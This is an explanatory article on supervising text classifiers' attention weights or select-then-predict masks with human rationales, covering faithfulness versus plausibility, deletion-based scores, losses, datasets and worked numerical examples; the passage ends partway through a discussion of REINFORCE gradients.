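# Training attention weights or hard selection masks on human rationales: which constrains what a text classifier uses

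## Rationales, attention weights and selection masks

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Developers usually train one on examples labelled by human annotators, who can also mark the words that justify each label. These marked words form a human rationale, which narrows down the words responsible for the label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) introduced the practice in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. Their annotators highlighted the phrases in a film review that would persuade someone to see the film or stay away. The classifier was a support vector machine, a simple model that gives each word in the vocabulary its own weight. Zaidan and colleagues trained it to be less confident about a review once they had deleted a marked phrase, and accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%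 at their largest training size.

With neural networks, researchers can use the marks in two other ways. Attention supervision penalizes the network during training when its attention weights, which set how much each word counts in an internal average, differ from the human rationale. Mask supervision trains a selector to cut the text down to the words an annotator would mark, and a separate predictor then labels what remains. Both methods highlight some words as the explanation for the label, but the highlights show attention weights in the first method and the predictor's entire input in the second.

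### From words to a label

Take the one-sentence review "The film was surprisingly dull", with the label negative. The annotator has marked "surprisingly dull".

A classifier first splits the sentence into tokens, the units it works with. Here each word is one token, though many models break rarer words into pieces. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe the usual next steps. The model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. At this stage "dull" has the same vector in every sentence. An encoder then processes the whole sequence and mixes in information from the other tokens to produce a new vector for each token, called its contextual vector. So the contextual vector for "dull" in a film review differs from the one for "dull" in a sentence about a knife.

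Attention combines the five contextual vectors into one. The model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose the scores are 0, 1, 0, 2 and 3. The weights come out at about 0.03, 0.08, 0.03, 0.23 and 0.62. They are never negative and, apart from rounding, they sum to one. The output layer then receives the weighted average

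h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + α₃h₃ + α₄h₄ + α₅h₅

where h₁ to h₅ are the contextual vectors and α₁ to α₅ the attention weights. Softmax can make a weight tiny but never exactly zero, so every token's vector contributes something.

That is the simple case, with one layer of attention on top of an encoder. Transformers such as BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, apply attention in stacked layers, each with several parallel "heads", so researchers have to choose which weights to show. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights of a given head and layer, either from the position of a special token at the start of the text or averaged over all positions. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses the weights from the special token's position and presents the tokens with the highest weights as the model's "rationale".

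A hard selection mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per token, and the predictor receives only the tokens with a one. A model that combines a selector with such a predictor is called a select-then-predict model. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) built an influential one in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. Their selector computes a probability of keeping each word and draws a mask from those probabilities. In one of their beer reviews, the words that should be kept for a five-star rating of the beer's look are "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Lei and colleagues gave the selector no human rationales and trained it only to keep the selection short, coherent and good enough for the prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, added a variant that also trains the selector on those rationales.

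The original papers use conflicting names for the selector and the predictor. Lei and colleagues call the selector the "generator" and the predictor the "encoder", while DeYoung and colleagues call the selector the "encoder" and the predictor the "decoder".

For the example sentence, the two mechanisms look like this:

| Token | Human rationale | Attention weight | Hard selection mask |
|---|---|---|---|
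| The | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| film | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| was | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| surprisingly | 1 | 0.23 | 1 |
| dull | 1 | 0.62 | 1 |

In the attention model, the part that outputs the label receives a single vector blended from all five tokens, with about 85% of the weight on the two marked ones. In the select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the text "surprisingly dull". *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) points out that a mask value of 0.25 cannot multiply a discrete token, so fractional masks have to act on the vectors.

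### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it matches what people consider the reason for the label, and faithful if it matches what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate these two properties, and that doing so is dangerous.

An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose that, in some training set, reviewers who wrote "film" were harsher than those who wrote "movie", and the classifier learned to rely on the word "film". If it labels "The film was surprisingly dull" negative, highlighting "surprisingly dull" would convince readers. But the classifier would also label "The film was surprisingly good" negative, because it relies on "film".

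Jain and Wallace's trained classifier correctly judged a film review to be negative, with an output of 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive, and its attention weights emphasised the word "waste". Holding the rest of the model fixed, they then found a very different set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same output. They conclude that highlighting the attended words is misleading, since "waste" and "was" cannot both be the main reason for the output. The swap shows that the output did not depend on the emphasis on "waste", but the word itself may still have had an influence, because the encoder may have spread information about it into the vectors of neighbouring words.

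How much harm an unfaithful explanation can do depends on who sees it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Explanations can also help people perform better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine another system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

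Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a measure of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. It follows, they add, that nobody can supply training labels for faithfulness either. A human rationale records what an annotator found relevant, usually without reference to any model, so training on it aims at plausibility. Any gain in faithfulness has to come from the model's design or as a side effect of the training, and it has to be tested separately. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, because every explanation simplifies.

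### Scores based on deletion

The usual tests delete words and watch the output. DeYoung and colleagues define two scores. Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on the full text x, and r for the tokens in the explanation. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Both scores track the probability of the label the model predicts for the full text, even if the shortened text would get another label. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model loses confidence without the highlighted words, while low sufficiency is good because it means those words alone keep the prediction nearly intact. The name "sufficiency" confuses people because an explanation that suffices scores near zero.

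Here are both scores for the explanation "surprisingly dull", with invented probabilities for three classifiers that all call the full sentence negative:

| Classifier | Full sentence | "The film was" | "surprisingly dull" | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the marked words | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Relies on "film" | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
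| Can use either | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The third row shows why both measures are needed. Its sufficiency is as good as the first classifier's, but deleting the explanation changes almost nothing because "film" supports the same label. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) describes this pattern as evidence that is sufficient on its own but not necessary to the model. That paper reverses the sufficiency scale, so higher scores are better.

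Either score can also fall below zero. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) show a film-review snippet for which the model is more confident of the positive label when given only "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the whole text, because the unmarked words lower its confidence. They prefer to interpret sufficiency as measuring how much the context matters, which is closer to what the formula computes.

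The formulas require a definite set of tokens to delete, so attention weights must first be converted into one. DeYoung and colleagues take the highest-weighted tokens, as many as annotators mark on average in that dataset. In the example, the two highest-weighted tokens are "surprisingly dull", the same two that the mask selects. As an alternative, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the test on the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results.

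Deleting words can leave text such as "The film was", which no one would write as a review, and a classifier may respond oddly to text unlike its training data. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists this problem along with the loss of useful context, and recommends treating the two scores as specific diagnostic tests and considering them alongside other properties of an explanation.

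### Scores for agreement with the annotator

Two further scores compare the explanation with the human rationale and leave the model's behaviour out of it. They measure plausibility.

Token F1 compares the explanation with the annotator's rationale token by token. Precision is the share of the explanation's tokens that the annotator also marked, recall is the share of the marked tokens that the explanation includes, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If the explanation is "was surprisingly dull" and the annotator marked only two of those three tokens, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and token F1 is 0.8.

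Intersection-over-union F1 (IOU F1) scores whole stretches of text. For each pair of stretches, one from the explanation and one from the human rationale, it divides the number of tokens they share by the number that either contains. DeYoung and colleagues count a match when the result is above 0.5, then compute F1 over the matches. When a rationale is short, one word can change IOU F1 from 0 to 1. If the rationale is "surprisingly dull", the explanation "was surprisingly dull" shares two tokens out of three with it, so it matches and scores 1. The explanation "dull" shares one out of two, which is exactly 0.5, so it scores 0 even though its token F1 is 0.67.

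### The datasets

Five datasets recur in this research.

- Movie reviews: Zaidan and colleagues used 2,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half positive and half negative, and one annotator marked phrases in 1,800 of them.
- e-SNLI: Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, had annotators highlight the deciding words in pairs of sentences, where the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).
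- MultiRC: Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, collected about 6,000 questions on short paragraphs. Each question needs more than one sentence to answer, and its writer recorded which ones.
- FEVER: *FEVER* (2018) is a fact-checking dataset. *CFEVER* (2024) gives its size as 185,445 claims, which annotators judged supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and for which they found evidence sentences in Wikipedia.
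- HateXplain: Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab with the labels hate speech, offensive and normal. Two or three annotators marked words in each hateful or offensive post, on average about 5.5 tokens, where a typical post in the dataset has 23.

Human rationales are phrases in the film reviews, often single words in e-SNLI, and whole sentences in MultiRC and FEVER. They are not always complete. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators not to go out of their way to mark everything, and in a comparison of four annotators, individual averages ranged from 5 to 11 phrases per review. An explanation can therefore lose precision by including a word that one annotator left unmarked but another would have marked. On HateXplain, Muscato and colleagues report an agreement of 0.49 between annotators' rationales, on a scale where 1 is perfect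 and 0 is chance.

Some of the marking rules also make the marks depend on the label. Camburu and colleagues allowed highlighting only in the second sentence of a neutral pair, and required at least one highlighted word in the first sentence for the other two labels. The position of the marks alone therefore separates neutral pairs from the rest. In HateXplain, normal posts have no marks.

### What the highlighting leaves open

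Suppose a classifier labels the example sentence negative and shows "surprisingly dull" as its explanation. To what extent does the model's design or training prevent the words "The film was" from affecting the label?

Under attention, those three words keep a small share of the average, and the encoder has already mixed them into the vectors of the other two. The hard selection mask deletes them before the predictor starts, but they can still affect the label, because the selector has processed the whole sentence and its choice can itself carry information. *Hide&amp;Seek* (2026) constructs a selector that leaves out a particular input exactly when that input's value falls in a certain range, paired with a predictor that treats the omission as evidence of the value.

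## Training attention weights on human rationales

Attention supervision adds a second term to the loss, the number that training tries to make small. An ordinary classifier has only a classification loss, usually cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the model puts the probability of "negative" at 0.7 for "The film was surprisingly dull", this loss is 0.36. Attention supervision changes the total to

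total loss = classification loss + λ × attention loss

The attention loss measures how far the attention weights are from the human rationale, and λ, which the developers choose, sets how much this loss counts in training. At λ = 0, the rationale has no effect. A larger λ pushes the attention weights closer to the rationale, even if predictions get worse. The model uses rationales only during training and computes attention weights for new texts without them.

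The formula does not specify what target to derive from the marks, how to measure the distance from that target, or which of the model's attention weights to train.

### From marks to a target

Attention weights sum to one, but marks usually don't. With "surprisingly dull" marked, the example sentence has the marks (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), which sum to two. The simplest fix is to divide one evenly among the marked words, so the target becomes (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) and *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (2019) both use this target. This target treats all marked words as equally important, which the annotator didn't claim.

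When several annotators mark the same text, Mathew and colleagues average their marks and pass the averages through a softmax to get the target. Suppose all three annotators mark "dull" and two of them mark "surprisingly". The averages are (0, 0, 0, 0.67, 1), and a plain softmax turns them into about (0.13, 0.13, 0.13, 0.25, 0.35). This is a poor target because 39% of the attention would go to words nobody marked. Mathew and colleagues therefore first divide the averages by a temperature, which they tune on validation data. At a temperature of 0.2, the target is about (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.16, 0.83). The unmarked words now get almost no weight, but one annotator's omission gives "dull" about five times the weight of "surprisingly".

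A majority vote removes disagreement between annotators by keeping only the words most of them marked, while a union keeps every word that any of them marked. Kamp and colleagues compared the union with the intersection on HateXplain and mostly got better classification from the union.

Normal posts have no marked tokens, so Mathew and colleagues give them a uniform target, with equal attention on every token. A model that meets both kinds of target must concentrate its attention on the marked tokens in hateful posts and spread it evenly in normal ones. It has to distinguish the two before it computes the weights, so the distribution of attention comes to indicate the label. The alternative is to skip the attention loss for texts without marks.

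### Measuring the distance

Suppose that partway through training the model's attention on the example is (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4), against the target (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). A common choice of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each word it takes the logarithm of target over attention, multiplies by the target, and adds up the results:

KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) = 0.46 + 0.11 = 0.57

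The unmarked words drop out of the sum because their target is zero, but attention on them still raises the loss by leaving less for the marked words. Training moves each word's score, the number that goes into the softmax, in proportion to target minus attention. Here "surprisingly" gets the largest push upwards (0.3), "dull" a smaller one (0.1), and "film" the largest push downwards (0.2).

The cross-entropy between target and attention is 1.26 in the same case. It exceeds the KL divergence by the target's entropy, here 0.69, which doesn't depend on the attention weights, so both losses have the same gradient with respect to those weights.

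Mean absolute error is the easiest distance to check by hand, though the designs below use others. Here it is the average of the five differences (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1), which is 0.16. Mean squared error averages the squares of the differences. Some developers compute it against the raw marks (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) instead of the divided target, which gives 1.06 ÷ 5 = 0.212. This version cannot reach zero, because attention sums to one and so cannot be 1 on two words at once. Its minimum is 0.1, when attention is 0.5 on each marked word.

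These choices matter more than they seem to, because they rank imperfect attention differently:

| Attention | KL divergence | Mean absolute error | Squared error, divided target | Squared error, raw marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partway through training | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| Equal on all five words | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.060 | 0.280 |
| All on "dull" | infinite | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Half each on "surprisingly" and "dull" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |

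Putting all the attention on "dull" gives the worst loss under KL divergence, because the marked word "surprisingly" gets no weight. Under squared error against the raw marks, it scores better than the partly trained attention, because all the weight is on a marked word. So KL divergence heavily penalizes attention that misses any part of the rationale, while squared error against raw marks mainly penalizes attention on unmarked words.

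Other variants in the literature include binary cross-entropy and inverse KL divergence. Kamp and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, which treats each token as a separate yes-or-no prediction and gives 0.59 for the partly trained attention. Like squared error against raw marks, it has a minimum above zero (0.28 here). Inverse KL divergence swaps the target and the attention. It is infinite if any attention falls on a word whose target is zero, so zero targets must be replaced with small positive values.

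Muscato and colleagues tried several of these losses within one training scheme. With targets that keep the annotators' disagreement, they report a token F1 of 0.681 on HateXplain for KL divergence and only 0.474 for cross-entropy. Those two losses should train the attention in the same way, and the researchers used matching losses for the labels. The gap probably comes from implementation details or chance, as they trained with a single fixed random seed. Small differences between attention losses are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

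Values of λ are just as hard to compare across papers, because the effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the distance. Mathew and colleagues chose 100 with cross-entropy, based on classification performance. *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* fixes it at 4 with KL divergence, and Kamp and colleagues add the two losses without weighting them. In the example, moving from the partly trained attention to the best possible attention reduces the distance by 0.57 under KL divergence but only 0.112 under squared error against raw marks.

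### Which attention weights to train

A model with one attention layer has one set of weights to supervise. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 sets, and each token has its own weights in every set.

Mathew and colleagues supervised the final layer's attention weights from the special token at the start of the text. The output layer reads that token's vector, which is meant to draw on words in the proportions the annotators gave. Kamp and colleagues also chose the last layer, because it is closest to the prediction, and tried no others in order to limit computation. But by the last layer of BERT, the vector at "dull" has already passed through eleven layers that mix in information from other words, and the loss affects only how much weight that vector gets.

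Results also depend on which token's attention is supervised. Muscato and colleagues got their best results on HateXplain by averaging the attention from all positions, but on HateBRXplain, a similar dataset of 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments, using the start token alone worked best. Kamp and colleagues also tried Pythia and GPT-Neo, and suspected that supervision would work less well on these models because each token can attend only to earlier ones.

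### Weighting whole sentences

The earliest neural design applied supervision to sentences rather than words. In *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016) worked with long documents in which a few sentences determine the label. They applied a convolutional neural network (CNN), which scans short runs of words for useful patterns, to each sentence separately.

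Their training has two steps, without a joint loss. In the first, the network learns to sort sentences into three kinds: rationales for a positive label, rationales for a negative label, and neutral sentences. Most sentences are neutral, so Zhang and colleagues sampled the three kinds equally. In the second step the network learns to label documents. It multiplies each sentence's vector by the larger of its two rationale probabilities and adds up the results. Suppose a review reads "The plot follows two brothers. The film was surprisingly dull." If the network gives the first sentence at most a 0.05 chance of being a rationale and the second a 0.9 chance of being a negative one, then

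document vector = 0.05 × (first sentence) + 0.9 × (second sentence)

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a supervised form of attention, although the weights need not sum to one. They compared it with a version that learned ordinary attention over sentences from the document labels alone. On the film reviews, where they counted any sentence containing a marked phrase as a rationale, the supervised version reached 90.43% accuracy and the unsupervised one 86.69%. Adding up the sentences without weights gave 87.14%, so attention helped there only when it was trained on rationales. The supervised version also did better on four medical tasks, which ask whether the report of a clinical trial shows signs of bias. On whether the trial assigned patients at random, it scored 77.42% and the unsupervised version 74.14%.

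Unlike most later designs, this one encodes each sentence separately, so the vector for "The film was surprisingly dull" contains nothing from the sentence about the brothers. A low weight on a sentence therefore reduces the contribution of its words.

A sentence's effect on the label depends on both its weight and its vector, so the sentences with the highest rationale probabilities aren't necessarily the ones the model relied on most, although Zhang and colleagues say they are by construction. A sentence with a weight of 0.3 and strong evidence in its vector can outweigh one with a weight of 0.9 and weak evidence. Small weights also add up. The trial reports have about 300 sentences each, and 299 neutral sentences at a weight of 0.01 have a combined weight of about 3, more than three times that of a single rationale at 0.9. The second training step also keeps adjusting the word vectors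 and pattern detectors to predict the document label, while the part that turns sentence vectors into rationale probabilities stays fixed, so the weights can drift away from what the annotators marked.

Their conclusion suggests a hybrid for future work that would add an extra loss when attention disagrees with the marked sentences. Later papers on attention supervision use this method.

### Translating marks into machine attention

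Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, doubted that human rationales make a good target for attention weights. Rationales are binary, vary between annotators, and don't reflect the model's architecture. In a hotel review, an annotator judging cleanliness marked all of "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom". A classifier with plenty of training data would put most of its attention on "cleanest", "rooms", "clean" and "bathroom", and little on words such as "but" and "so".

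Bao and colleagues trained a network to convert human rationales into the attention weights that a well-trained classifier would have. They trained it on beer reviews, with 30,000 to 43,000 labelled examples for each of three aspects (look, aroma and palate), and applied it to hotel reviews, with only 200 labelled examples for each of location, cleanliness and service.

1. Train an attention classifier on the beer reviews and record its attention weights. With so much data, Bao and colleagues take these to be of high quality.
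2. Produce rationales for the same beer reviews. Marking tens of thousands by hand would cost too much, so a select-then-predict model of the kind Lei and colleagues built supplies them.
3. Train an encoder whose vectors look alike for beer and hotel reviews, using unlabelled hotel reviews. Without this step, the translation might work only on the vocabulary of beer.
4. Train the translator. From the encoder's vectors, the marks, and how often each word appears in rationales for the task, it has to predict the attention recorded in the first step.
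5. Give the translator the 200 hotel reviews with their human rationales, and record the attention it produces.
6. Train the hotel classifier on the labels plus an attention loss, with the translated attention as the target.

The first, third and fourth steps happen together, under one combined loss. The last step uses cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. Cosine distance ignores the overall scale of each list, so the raw marks don't need to be rescaled. In the example, the partly trained attention has a cosine distance of 0.17 from the marks.

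The paper includes the comparison that matters most here. One rival classifier has the same architecture and the same head start from the beer reviews, but uses the human marks directly as its attention target. Another ignores the marks. An "oracle" uses attention taken from a classifier trained on a large set of labelled hotel reviews, which a developer short of data would not have. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

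| Hotel aspect | No attention target | Human marks | Translated attention | Oracle attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 80.42 | 82.10 | 84.52 | 85.43 |
| Cleanliness | 86.95 | 87.15 | 90.66 | 92.09 |
| Service | 87.37 | 86.40 | 89.93 | 92.42 |
| Average | 84.91 | 85.22 | 88.37 | 89.98 |

Training attention directly on the human rationales barely helps on average, and it worsens results on the service aspect. Translated attention reduces errors by about 21% compared with direct supervision. Bao and colleagues report a smaller reduction, 15.08%, because they compare with the best competing method on each aspect. For cleanliness and service, that method is Zhang and colleagues' sentence-weighting CNN.

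Results for transfer between aspects of beer are similar, with smaller gaps. Translated attention averages 77.57% accuracy, direct marks average 75.42%, and the oracle averages only 0.40 points more than translated attention. Direct marks again did worse than no attention target in one case, palate, where accuracy fell from 74.66% to 73.40%.

Bao and colleagues also measured the cosine distance between each target and the oracle attention. It was 0.52 to 0.59 for the human marks and 0.24 to 0.31 for the translated attention. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a list of zeros and ones can't match graded weights, but it fits the accuracy results. Removing the loss term that makes the vectors of the two kinds of review look alike lowers accuracy on location from 84.52% to 82.36%.

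Marking rationales roughly doubles the cost of annotation, so the same money could buy more labels. Bao and colleagues found that a classifier without rationales needed 800, 3,100 and 1,900 labelled reviews on the three hotel aspects to match their classifier, which used 200. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because it also used the labelled beer reviews.

These results are evidence only about accuracy. A classifier trained towards the oracle attention labels reviews well, but nobody checked whether that attention showed which words the classifier relied on. The results do suggest a conflict between two aims of attention supervision, improving accuracy and matching human rationales. The target that helped the classifier most was a revised version of the annotators' marks that was further from what a person would highlight.

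### Supervising one head of BERT

In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen and colleagues return to the raw marks, with a much larger model. Their method, Supervised Rational Attention, takes the attention from BERT's start token in one head of one layer and compares it with the majority-vote marks. For a post of L tokens,

attention loss = (1/L) × [(α₁ − r₁)² + … + (α_L − r_L)²]

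where α₁ to α_L are the attention weights and r₁ to r_L the marks, each 0 or 1. This is the squared error against raw marks from the worked example, floor included. If a post has d marked tokens, the loss cannot fall below (d − 1)² ÷ (d × L). For 5 marked tokens out of 23, close to the average in HateXplain, the floor is 0.14. The floor does no harm by itself, since the best attention is still an even split over the marked tokens. But as the comparison of distances showed, this loss is lenient about attention that settles on only some of them.

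Eilertsen and colleagues multiply the attention loss by 10. In the example, this increases the possible reduction in loss from 0.112 to 1.12. A classifier that gives each of three labels an equal chance has a classification loss of 1.10, so the two terms have about the same influence. Normal posts and posts without marks contribute only a classification loss.

They supervise head 7 of layer 8 (both numbered from zero) in a model with twelve layers. To see whether the choice mattered, they repeated the training with layers 6 to 11, averaging over the heads, and with each of the twelve heads in layer 8. Token F1 stayed between 0.639 and 0.657, and the classification score (macro F1, which averages F1 over the three labels) between 0.665 and 0.687. They picked layer 8, head 7 as a good balance of classification and explanation, though judging by these scores, nearly any other choice would have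 worked.

Eilertsen and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the prediction depends little on any single head. The loss acts directly on the attention weights of only one of the 144 heads. The eleven other heads in the same layer can still carry information from any word to the start token, and so can all the heads in the three layers above. If training can make almost any head's weights match the human rationale with almost no change in classification, those weights may reveal little about the rest of the network.

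Supervising attention does change the weights a great deal. For the post "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants", BERT without attention supervision put its largest weights on "you" (0.29), "go" (0.16) and "back" (0.12). With supervision, "all" had 0.45 and "hate" 0.39, the two words that annotators had identified as decisive, according to the paper. But the hostility is arguably in "go back to where you came from", and the post denies hating all immigrants, so attention that closely matches the annotators' choices can still give a reader an odd explanation.

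The classifier's predictions can also change. Another post compares refugees to rabid foxes in a chicken coop, and its correct label is hate speech. The unsupervised model gave that label a probability of 7% and the supervised model gave it 39%, though both still rated "offensive" as more likely. The attention loss could in principle have caused this change, because its gradients adjust the layers that the classifier uses, but one example isn't enough to show that it did.

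### Explaining a classifier without changing it

ExpNet, the method in *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026), uses human rationales without changing the classifier. It first trains BERT on the labels in the usual way and then freezes it. A second, very small network then learns to predict from BERT's attention which words a person would mark.

For each token, ExpNet takes two attention weights from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, one from the start token to that token and one in the opposite direction. These 24 numbers pass through 16 hidden units to a single output, the estimated probability that the token belongs to the human rationale. The network has only 417 parameters. It is trained on texts that BERT labelled correctly, on the assumption that attention may be unreliable when BERT is wrong, but it can produce explanations for any text.

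Mihaila tested ExpNet on three tasks, each time training it on two and having it explain the third. The tasks were detecting hate speech in HateXplain, classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Human annotators marked the rationales in the test sentences for all three tasks, but a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked the training sentences for sentiment and grammar. ExpNet had the highest token F1 on every task. It scored 0.473 on hate speech, compared with 0.396 for the best of twelve established explanation methods, 0.398 compared with 0.350 on sentiment, and 0.468 compared with 0.356 on grammar. The grammar result is weaker than the scores suggest, because marking words at random scored 0.387, better than all twelve established methods and just below the lower end of ExpNet's margin of error (0.468 ± 0.079).

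Mihaila argues that plausibility, which token F1 measures, is a better yardstick than faithfulness, at least for high-stakes uses where people have to understand the explanation. He distrusts the usual tests of faithfulness for three reasons. Deleting words produces unnatural texts. A network often has several routes to the same answer, so a word it used may seem unimportant because another route takes over when the word is deleted. And nobody knows the correct explanation, so the tests can't be checked against it.

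Those weaknesses are real, but agreement with annotators is not a substitute, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave. If BERT labelled the example negative because of "film", but its attention patterns around "surprisingly dull" resembled those around words people usually mark, ExpNet would highlight "surprisingly dull" and score perfectly on agreement.

ExpNet's only input is attention weights, not the words themselves, so its explanations depend on something inside the model and it cannot simply memorise that "dull" is a negative word. But it is trained to use any attention pattern that predicts human marks, whether or not BERT's output depends on that pattern. This is riskiest when BERT is wrong. ExpNet was trained only on correct predictions, where the annotators' reasons supported BERT's label, so it may highlight words that support the right answer even when BERT gives the wrong one.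 Mihaila says that users should read the results as "explanations aligned with annotator reasoning patterns" and not as ground truth.

Because BERT stays frozen, its predictions are identical with and without ExpNet. The human rationales change what the user sees but do not limit which words the classifier can use.

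## Training hard selection masks on human rationales

Most later select-then-predict models build on the design of Lei and colleagues, which learns what to keep without any human rationales. In the simpler version, the selector decides on each word separately. In another, each decision also depends on the earlier ones, which helps it to pick whole phrases. The selector draws a mask at random from its probabilities, and the cost of one draw is

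cost = prediction error + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped)

The second term, the sparsity penalty, favours short selections, and the third, the continuity penalty, favours unbroken ones. In "The film was surprisingly dull", selecting "surprisingly dull" or selecting "film" and "dull" keeps two words either way, but the phrase has one switch between dropped and kept words and the separate words have three. If the predictor does equally well with both, the total loss is 2λ₂ lower for the phrase.

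The penalties control the amount and shape of the selected text, while the prediction error determines which words are selected. This worked well on beer reviews. When the selector kept 14% of the text to predict the rating for a beer's appearance, 96.3% of the words it kept came from sentences that annotators had assigned to that aspect. The figure was 80.6% for an attention model's top-weighted words when a similar amount of text was selected. The test is lenient because any word from the right sentence counts as correct.

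A word can predict the label without being a reason for it. In *Towards Faithful Explanations* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a selector trained without human rationales picked the words "received a lukewarm response" from a negative film review. Descriptions of other people's reactions correlate with negative reviews, but the annotator hadn't marked this one as the reviewer's reason. A selector trained only on labels can't distinguish such correlations from reasons.

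### Adding the marks

Mask supervision gives the selector a target for each token: keep it if the annotator marked it, and drop it otherwise. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the selector gives to the correct decision. Suppose the selection probabilities for the example are 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9:

| Token | Human rationale | Selection probability | Loss |
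|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| film | 0 | 0.3 | 0.357 |
| was | 0 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| surprisingly | 1 | 0.7 | 0.357 |
| dull | 1 | 0.9 | 0.105 |

The mean loss is 0.206. A threshold of 0.5 turns the probabilities into the mask (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), so the predictor receives only "surprisingly dull".

Unlike attention weights, selection probabilities don't have to sum to one. The probabilities for both marked words can approach 1 together, so the raw marks work as a target and the loss can fall to zero. But a low loss doesn't guarantee that the mask selects exactly the marked words. If the probability for "film" rose from 0.49 to 0.51, the mean loss would increase by only 0.008, but the predictor would now receive "film surprisingly dull".

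DeYoung and colleagues add the mask loss to the classification loss and keep Lei and colleagues' penalties. These penalties matter less when every training text has marks, because the marks already show how much to keep and where. The fully supervised baseline that Yue and colleagues describe drops the penalties, but it also stops restricting the predictor to the selected words. The predictor reads the full text while the selector tags words in parallel. So a model described as "supervised rationalization" may have been trained on a mask even though every word can still influence the label.

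When the selector and predictor are separate, the mask loss changes only the selector. The human rationale affects the predictor through the text the selector passes to it.

### Getting a gradient past the threshold

Neural networks learn by making small changes that reduce the loss. The mask loss suits this method because it varies smoothly with the selection probabilities, whereas the classification loss changes only when a probability crosses the threshold. Raising the probability for "surprisingly" from 0.70 to 0.71 leaves the mask, the predictor's input and the classification loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero. At the threshold, the input jumps and the gradient is undefined.

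Averaging the loss over every possible mask would restore a smooth dependence, but the number of masks doubles with each token, from 32 for five tokens to more than eight million for 23. Researchers therefore use three main approximations.

Lei and colleagues used REINFORCE, which samples zero-or-one masks and makes those with a lower loss more likely. For each sampled mask, it changes a word's score by −loss × (mask value − selection probability). Suppose one mask keeps "surprisingly" and "dull" with a loss of 0.2, and another keeps "film" and "dull" with a loss of 0.8. "Surprisingly" has a selection probability of 0.7, so its score changes by −0.2 × (1 − 0.7) = −0.06 for the first mask and −0.8 × (0 − 0.7) = 0.56 for the second, an average increase of 0.25. The score for "film" falls by the same amount. But the score for "dull", which both masks keep, falls by 0.05, and the score for "The",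 which both drop, rises by 0.05. These last two changes are noise. They arise because REINFORCE uses the whole mask's loss to update every word, and they cancel out only over many samples.

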